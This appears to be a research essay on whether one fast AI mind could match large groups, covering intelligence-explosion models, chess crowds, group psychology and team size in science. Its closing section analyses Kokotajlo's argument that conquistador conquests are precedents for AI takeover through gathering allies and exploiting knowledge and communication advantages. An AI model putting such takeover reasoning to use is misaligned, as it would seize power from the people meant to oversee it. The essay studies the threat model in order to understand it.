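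Most people would expect SlowCorp to get little done in its week, even with 500 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could achieve as much in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they think it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks fast copies would add little because experiments are the bottleneck has to explain why SlowCorp would not do almost as well as NormalCorp.

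The comparison already allows for losses from working in parallel. Staff numbers rise fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. These two increases are worth about the same if λ is 0.7 for the smaller workforce and 0.3 for the larger one, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

One commenter objected that AI companies have adapted to the number of chips and people they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. It could not finish an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked with these proportions would train its models in a day and would have automated most routine tests. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from unsuitable methods rather than too little thinking, and AutomatedCorp has no corresponding advantage. The objection is good, though the commenter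 could not say how much faster a better-adapted SlowCorp would be.

Greenblatt and Lifland had anticipated some of this. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and look at a human company the way we look at AutomatedCorp. They argue that we should expect the step from the aliens to us and the step from us to AutomatedCorp to have similar effects, unless we have reason to think extra thought stops being useful at exactly the human level. But the aliens would also have adapted to their own circumstances, so the example does not answer the commenter's objection.

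Another dispute is about how large experiments need to be. Some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, and others, such as training a model to reason, might show no benefit on a small one. If progress depends on tests close to the full size of the best models, the number of chips limits how many tests can be run, and fast copies can only choose them better. Greenblatt replies that the copies could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that this would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms. That is a large loss, but a company that really did move 20 times as fast would make it up in under three months.

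The copies also use up chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of chips for experiments should run no copies if their ideas are only as good as those of its best researcher. That goes too far, because a company has only a few people of that quality, and they think at ordinary speed. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, each copy needs about ten H100s, so all 200,000 take up a fifth of the company's chips. Even if progress were strictly proportional to the number of experiments, losing those chips would slow it by 20%, and better choices of experiment might easily make up for that.

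Copies that think alike may also repeat each other's work. Another commenter suggested that 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times, and so thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answers that most of the advantage comes from speed. At a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers helps only about as much as making the original workers five times faster, and the copies are already 50 times faster.

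### Davidson and Houlden's model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, asks what happens after the first speed-up, when AI copies improve the software that they themselves run on. The model starts when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster. It keeps the number of chips fixed and has three equations:

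Ṡ = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the quality of the software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves. Research input R combines thinking, L, with computing for experiments, C. In the third equation, software improvements feed back into research, because better software lets the same chips do more thinking. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting values. The exponent α is the importance of thinking relative to experiments, λ allows for losses from working in parallel, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

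Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software quality approaches a limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress slows from then on.

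The allowance for parallel work applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the rate of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each copy 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. To match the 30-fold speed-up by adding copies alone, the company would need about 290 times as many.

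Suppose one mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 replaced all 4,000 staff of NormalCorp and used the same chips. By the same formula, software would improve about 2.6 times as fast as before with λ at 0.6, and about six times as fast with λ at 0.4. The formula probably overstates these gains, because λ is likely to be higher for the first few members of a team than for later ones.

For the simulations Davidson and Houlden did not rely on the figure of 15. They looked at several estimates of the initial speed-up, including a survey of five AI researchers, and settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges:

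| Overall AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They think that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take a fundamentally new approach to AI. The number of chips stays fixed in the model, and software accounts for only half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

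The results depend heavily on the second equation, which lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. In economists' terms, it has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 instead, with thinking and experiments equally important at the start. If both begin at 1, research input becomes

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

The copies raise L to about 231 (30 for speed, times 30^0.6 for numbers) while C stays at 1. R then rises to 1.99, compared with 15 in Davidson and Houlden's equation. R would never reach 2, however many copies the company added. Both versions give thinking the same importance today, so they are difficult to tell apart until somebody greatly increases the amount of thinking.

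Later models include more of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that Davidson and Houlden's S combines. In its model, software that needs less compute to run increases the number of automated researchers, while more capable software raises the limit on what they can achieve but adds no researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, growth cannot even remain exponential.

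### A ceiling on parallel work

In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of copies speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the company has a hundred copies or a hundred million. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

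Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let people or AIs divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 researchers, the most its tools allow to work usefully at once, and increases the number to a million. With λ at 0.6, the older models would predict progress 16 times as fast, while Trammell's predicts no change until the tools improve.

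What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast those tools get better:

1. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the older models are right.
2. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later.
3. If they improve just fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

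The ceiling exists because experiments contain long chains of steps that extra chips cannot shorten, and because researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from replacing people with AI copies, which should be easier to coordinate, but the copies' similarity is also a drawback. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he thinks developers could eventually make copies more varied than any human team.

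He does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which does not require more copies. Under the theory, a single fast mind would avoid one of the two obstacles, because it has nobody to coordinate with, but it would still face the long chains of steps inside each experiment.

### Which inputs are measured?

Few of the numbers in these models come from direct measurement:

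| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available to OpenAI | 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 | Estimated from company reports |
| Tokens needed for an hour of human work | 100,000 to 1 million | Measured for GPT-5 on software tasks |
| Return to research, r | 1.2 | Measured at 1.4 for image recognition, then adjusted by judgement |
| Parallel exponent, λ | 0.6 | Guessed |
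| Importance of thinking relative to experiments, α | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | Largely guessed |
| Ceiling on parallel research | None given | Not yet measured |

The value of r started as a measurement but now depends heavily on judgement. Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden doubled this figure because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 because the number of chips would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to explore, and finally to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would be gone. Each adjustment is reasonable, but a 20% error in any one of them could decide whether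 progress speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6.

Better evidence is possible. Evaluators have begun to estimate how much AI has accelerated research inside AI companies, but a company that adds AI usually adds chips and people too, so it is hard to separate speed from numbers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Experimenters could also compare speed with numbers by giving a single agent more time and seeing how large a group it can match.

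## Studies of human groups and individuals

Nobody can speed a person up to see how large a group they would match. But champions have played chess against thousands of people at once, and psychologists have compared groups with individuals on many smaller problems.

### Two games against the world

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov moved every other day, voters had 18 hours to vote on a reply, and the reply with the most votes became the crowd's move (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

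Most of the 50,000 people who played against Kasparov did little analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000. Between 90 and 95% of them saw only the moves recommended by four official advisers, aged 14 to 19. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected their ideas and those of several grandmasters in a public tree of possible moves and replies. The essay *Kasparov versus the World* explains that the tree gave the team a common reference for discussion and voting. The voters followed Krush's advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, although Kasparov would normally have beaten her easily.

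Poor coordination caused the crowd trouble near the end but did not decide the game. On moves 51 and 52 voters narrowly rejected the bulletin board's choices, and on move 58 a delayed email kept Krush's advice from reaching them in time. Databases that solve every position with seven pieces have since shown that the game was a draw until move 54, when the voters followed Krush and the bulletin board into a losing pawn move. Another adviser had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw. The crowd lost because its best analysts misjudged a very hard position, and a better voting system would probably have led to the same move.

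Both sides used computers. Many voters ran chess programs at home, though programs of the time gave almost no useful advice in the final endgame. At the end, Kasparov's program found a forced checkmate in 28 moves. He was also hardly working alone, since he sometimes consulted two grandmasters and read the crowd's bulletin board during the game.

In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, started a similar game on Chess.com. *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World* gave voters 24 hours for each move and predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. The back-row pieces started in a semi-random order, so nobody could rely on memorised openings. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. On the fifth move 35% of voters chose a reply that would have given away a piece,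 and a sound move beat it by only 700 votes. Five coaches advised the crowd, which aimed to put up as much resistance as possible and kept trading pieces. Carlsen thought he had a small advantage early, then played imprecisely and never got another chance.

Chess.com's general rules forbid using chess programs during a game, but nobody could have watched 143,000 people. Any phone can run a program that plays far better than Carlsen, and one voter who cheated could have posted a convincing argument for the right move. Computer help may therefore have contributed to the draw, and there is no good way to tell how much.

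A larger crowd did worse against a weaker opponent later that year. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Levy Rozman, an International Master well below Carlsen's level, won in 41 moves. The coaches urged a quiet developing move, but the voters soon pushed a pawn that gave Rozman the initiative. Paul adds in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen drew one such game at age 11 and won another in 2014.

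These games mostly test numbers against talent, since the champion and the crowd had similar amounts of time and the champion thought at ordinary speed. One draw is weak evidence that the crowd was as strong as Carlsen, because good players often draw with slightly better ones. The games suggest that a crowd can play far above the level of its typical member when most voters follow a few good analysts, but they provide no evidence that another hundred thousand voters would help.

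### What extra thinking time buys

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master who helped the crowd analyse its 1999 game, has measured how much worse people play when they have less time. He compares their moves with those of a strong program and converts the result to the Elo scale, on which good club players are rated about 1600 and world champions about 2800. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

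Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, gives figures for three common time limits:

| Time per player for 60 moves | Strength compared with standard play | Gain per doubling, from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 575 points lower | |
| 25 minutes | 240 points lower | about 144 points |
| 150 minutes | standard | about 93 points |

Each doubling of time helps less than the one before. In the blog post *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan also endorsed another player's estimate that players would lose about 30 points if the standard time were cut by 25 to 30%. That implies a gain of only 60 to 70 points per doubling near the standard time.

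A 1,000-fold speed-up is about ten doublings, which at 65 rating points each would add 650 points. That is enough for a player to score about 98% against an equally good opponent thinking at normal speed. It would raise a strong amateur from 2000 to 2650, the level of a good grandmaster, who would still score only about 25% against Carlsen. A 1600 player would reach 2250, still far too weak to challenge Carlsen. The speed-up is therefore decisive between equals but does not make up for a large difference in skill.

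This extrapolates far beyond the data, because the sped-up player would think for 2,500 hours per game. The gain would be smaller if the returns to extra thinking time kept shrinking. It could be larger if the player made notes and tried out moves on a second board, which tournament rules forbid. The player could also spend some of that time studying chess and get better at it.

Measuring the value of thinking time by comparing quick moves with slow ones would be a mistake. Regan found that chess players rated 2000 to 2200 played at a superhuman level (about 3235) when they moved within ten seconds, and like beginners (about 1235) when they thought for 10 to 15 minutes. The quick moves were mostly obvious, while the slow ones came in positions where the players did not know what to do. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson and colleagues, 2016) found the same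 pattern in three-minute online games, where players blundered more often on the moves they spent longest on. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) studied professionals rated at least 2500 and, as Regan notes, also found that longer thought went with worse moves.

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison between speed and numbers. A program can split its search among several threads, which are streams of computation that run side by side. *Useful data*, a page of test results for the program Stockfish, reports that eight threads beat one thread by a margin worth 327 Elo points when both had the same time. But the eight threads lost by 66 points to a single thread that had eight times as long. Eight times the time was therefore worth about 393 points. If rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of time, the parallel exponent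 is

λ = 327 / 393 ≈ 0.83

and eight threads are worth one thread running 5.6 times as fast. *SMP SF Formula*, a forum discussion, quotes an older test with games six times as long, which gives 0.82.

This is one of the few direct measurements of λ, and it is well above the 0.4 to 0.55 that forecasters have suggested for AI research. However, Stockfish's threads read and write one shared memory without miscommunication, and there were only eight of them.

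### Groups and their best members

People who work together have to explain their thoughts aloud, which takes time but can also expose mistakes. An example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while a consonant behind the 4 would not.

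David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to college students in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Suppose a group succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. With 5.5 members on average, the expected success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^5.5 ≈ 40%

The groups did much better than that, so discussion must have led some of them to an answer that no member would have found alone.

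More time would probably not have helped the individuals as much, because most people who get the task wrong are satisfied with their answer and stop. An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) suggests a way around this. They asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. A fast mind could put its work aside for a subjective year and then read it as a stranger would, though it would still have the same blind spots as when it did the work.

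Groups can also get more out of each test. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked 760 students to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten digits. In each round, they could propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learn the answer in letters. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two people, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Working in groups could therefore help a laboratory that can run few experiments.

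In a 1958 study, four people who worked alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas between them as four people who brainstormed together. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) traced most of the loss to waiting for a turn to speak, which a single mind never has to do. They put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking. When the participants had to stay silent until the others finished, their output fell about as far as it did in real groups.

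A single mind also doesn't have to find out what its colleagues know. In a hidden-profile experiment, a group makes a decision, such as which job candidate to hire. Everyone gets some of the facts, and each person also gets facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favour the wrong choice, and people spend most of the discussion on them. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups and found that groups with information divided this way were eight times less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information.

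Whether a group does better than its best member also depends on the task's complexity. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked individuals and groups of three to assign students to rooms, under rules about who could live near whom. On complex versions, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions, they lost that advantage in efficiency. Most research problems are complex, so this favours the group, but the study compared three people with one person at normal speed and did not test an individual who had a thousand times as long.

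### Is there a collective intelligence factor?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported a similar pattern in groups. They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor explained over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor also predicted how well the groups did on a harder task afterwards, such as playing draughts against a computer.

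This factor had surprisingly little to do with how clever the members were. Its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one person dominated the conversation.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found almost the opposite in three studies with 312 people. Members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, partly because groups that put little effort into every task could make one seem to exist.

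The largest analysis so far supports Woolley. In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl, Young Ji Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester were more cautious in a review published the same year. They found that the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, but about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably, and few had measured individual intelligence.

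If Riedl and colleagues are right, many groups perform well below what their members could achieve, and a single mind would avoid some of that loss. But people could also recover part of it by organising their groups better. We can't infer from these studies how much a large institution loses, because they mostly involved small groups of strangers who met for a few hours. Members of a research institute have years to learn who is good at what.

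### Population size and lost tools

Grace's comparison of a Stone Age genius with an ordinary American assumes that cumulative culture accounts for most of what a person can do. The best-known test case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older Tasmanian sites, but both disappear from the record within the last 4,000 years or so.

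The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed that the population was too small to keep its skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and improve on it. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the learners' results vary. Skill improves only if the population is larger than

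N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The population needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill if α is eight times β, and about 4,600 if α is nine times β. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

The formula is fairly favourable to a fast mind. A mind that stores exact files of its own work loses very little in copying, so α is close to zero for everything it has written down. With N = 1, skill still rises as long as α is less than 0.577β. The mind could also make 1,000 attempts itself and keep the best, as a population of 1,000 does. This works for a proof or a piece of software, which it can check by thinking or with a computer, but someone has to go fishing to test a fish hook.

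Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) looked for the same effect in the fishing tools that ten societies in Oceania used before they had much contact with Europeans. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. Some islands didn't fit the pattern as well. Yap had 43 kinds with 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000. The evidence for the relationship is only suggestive, because the study covered ten societies and one was far larger than the rest.

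Experiments can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed 366 men how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then let them practise and copy each other in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved on it more often, and were better at retaining both skills.

But a similar experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) arranged 543 people in chains, in which each person could study planes made by one, two or four people in the previous generation. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person had one predecessor to copy. Those with two or four probably had too much to compare and remember. People who worked alone and made repeated attempts improved about as much as the chains with one predecessor.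 But a paper plane takes minutes to build and seconds to test, and few technologies can be tried so quickly.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues reject the whole explanation in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They object that in Henrich's model everyone can find and copy the best craftsman in the population, whereas children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. They also point to studies of hunter-gatherers in which local environmental risks, not population size, predicted toolkit complexity. On their view, Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich and several colleagues replied that what matters is how many people are in contact and can learn from each other, which a census of one group does not measure.

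That reply may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists rarely know who was in contact with whom. The critics have weakened the claim that population size drives technology, but not the claim that people depend on what earlier generations learned. Someone who grew up alone in Tasmania, for example, would not have invented two dozen tools. For a fast mind that can read the whole written record, the size of past populations matters less than how much of their knowledge they wrote down.

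### Team size in science

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) examined nearly 20 million papers and found that the average team in science and engineering grew from 1.9 authors in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. These figures exaggerate the benefit of working together, because teams have more colleagues to cite them and often more money.

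Jones (2009) suggested that teams have grown partly because knowledge accumulates. Newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they specialise more narrowly and need partners who know the rest. In support, he showed that the age at which inventors got their first patent was rising and that they were moving between fields less often. This constraint applies mostly to minds that learn at human speed, because a much faster mind could train in several fields before it needed a partner.

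Adding people to a laboratory brings diminishing returns. Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 heads of research groups in the life sciences in Britain. Larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output, and citations per paper hardly changed. They concluded that funders would usually get more from many small groups than from a few large ones. This fits a parallel exponent below 1, although the number of papers is a poor measure of how fast a project advances.

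Large and small teams may also do different kinds of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure of disruption based on what later authors cite:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If later works cite the paper but not its references, D is close to 1. If they cite both, D is negative. For example, a paper with a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20 has a D of 0.4.

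Single-author papers were the most disruptive on average. The typical paper's disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentile points as team size rose from one to 50. The pattern held when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes, so it does not simply reflect which people prefer to work alone. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, while large teams built on recent successes.

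Part of the difference comes from the kinds of projects that need many people. Einstein predicted gravitational waves on his own in 1916. The paper that announced their detection a century later had about a thousand authors, because it took many people to build and run detectors with arms four kilometres long. The paper confirmed an old theory, so later papers would be unlikely to cite it in place of earlier work.

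The measure is also in dispute. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) showed that D falls as reference lists get longer, whatever the papers contain. After correcting for this, they found that team size had a very small effect, and that above about eight authors, larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The citation data therefore give little support to the idea that working alone makes people more original, so a fast mind could not rely on having that advantage.

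## Historical conquests by small groups

In a few wars, a small party overthrew a society thousands of times its size. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three such cases to argue that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The cases concern advantage in a contest, not total output or a race to develop a technology.

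| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans at the start | About 500 | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, perhaps ten million people | Port cities around the Indian Ocean |
| Local fighters on the European side | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | More than 40,000 at the capture of Cuzco | Some in many battles |
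| Time taken | 28 months | One year to the capital, 40 to the end of Inca resistance | About nine years |

### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the peoples he met on his way inland and allied with others, above all the Tlaxcalans, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, an island capital of more than 200,000 people, as a guest. Within six months he had taken the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage.

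Cortés had sailed without the Cuban governor's permission, and in the spring of 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Soon after Cortés returned, the Spaniards had to flee by night. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, puts their losses at 400 to 600 men, and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans were also lost.

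The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies and built 13 small warships for the lake around Tenochtitlan. When the siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000. The city fell in August.

By these figures, which are Kokotajlo's own, the two armies were similar in size and Spaniards made up about 1% of their side. The siege is therefore a poor example of a thousand men beating a hundred thousand. The question is how so few people came to lead one side of a fairly even war.

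### Pizarro and Afonso

Pizarro's first victory was much more lopsided. In November 1532, in the town of Cajamarca, he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother. Atahualpa left his army outside and came into the square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked with guns, swords and horses, killed at least 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa without losing a soldier. They gave orders through him for eight months, then executed him. A year after the ambush, up to 300 Spaniards and a large native army took Cuzco, the capital.

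The Spanish found the Inca empire harder to hold than to seize. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for ten months. The last Inca stronghold fell only in 1572.

Afonso commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean and took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted to control ports rather than countries. He failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, although Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513.

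### Whose war was it?

The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Spaniards could not have defeated the Aztecs without native allies. The Tlaxcalans gave them tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

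The allies may also have made some of the decisions. Cortés told the king that he had massacred the lords of Cholula to prevent treachery. According to a Not Even Past review of a later book by Restall, the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for deserting them for the Aztecs.

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but she argues that Spanish technology kept those allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans asked for peace. They had seen that they could not protect their families from men with horses and steel, and they did not want a second powerful enemy. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since the allies supplied the numbers and Spanish weapons made the alliance worth having.

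The Tlaxcalans did not foresee direct rule from Spain. Carballo explains that empires in the region usually collected tribute and left local rulers in place, so the allies had no reason to expect it.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year as the essay, Kokotajlo describes conquest as self-reinforcing. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to face everyone at once. Growing from 500 fighters to 100,000 takes fewer than eight doublings. One participant asked why, then, nobody has conquered the world. Another replied that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Kokotajlo blamed slow communication, language barriers and weakening loyalty. A fast mind on a modern network would have little trouble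 with communication or language.

### Weapons, experience and disease

Historians disagree about which weapons mattered. Restall, in a book extract that appears in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), gives little credit to guns, which were scarce, slow to load and useless when the powder got damp. He considers the steel sword the only weapon whose value is beyond doubt. Townsend puts more weight on metal armour and on horses, since three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

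Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the result. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. Kokotajlo does not think they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had invaded unfamiliar societies before, while their opponents had never faced such an invasion. After reading more history, he reported in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

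This does not mean that the conquerors were unusually able. HistoryNet quotes Restall as calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" with extraordinary luck. An ordinary commander who knows how the last invasion went can still outmanoeuvre a brilliant one who has never heard of Spaniards. Knowledge of the enemy could also help the native side. The New York Review of Books describes Paquiquineo, a native convert on the eastern coast of North America who had lived among the Spaniards. He waited for the ships that had brought a party of missionaries to leave, then led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast.

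Smallpox is the most disputed factor. It reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and Kokotajlo notes that it broke out in Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled. Because it killed many of Cortés's allies as well as Moctezuma's successor, both Kokotajlo and Townsend doubt that it decided the war. Kokotajlo gives Cortés at least a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived.

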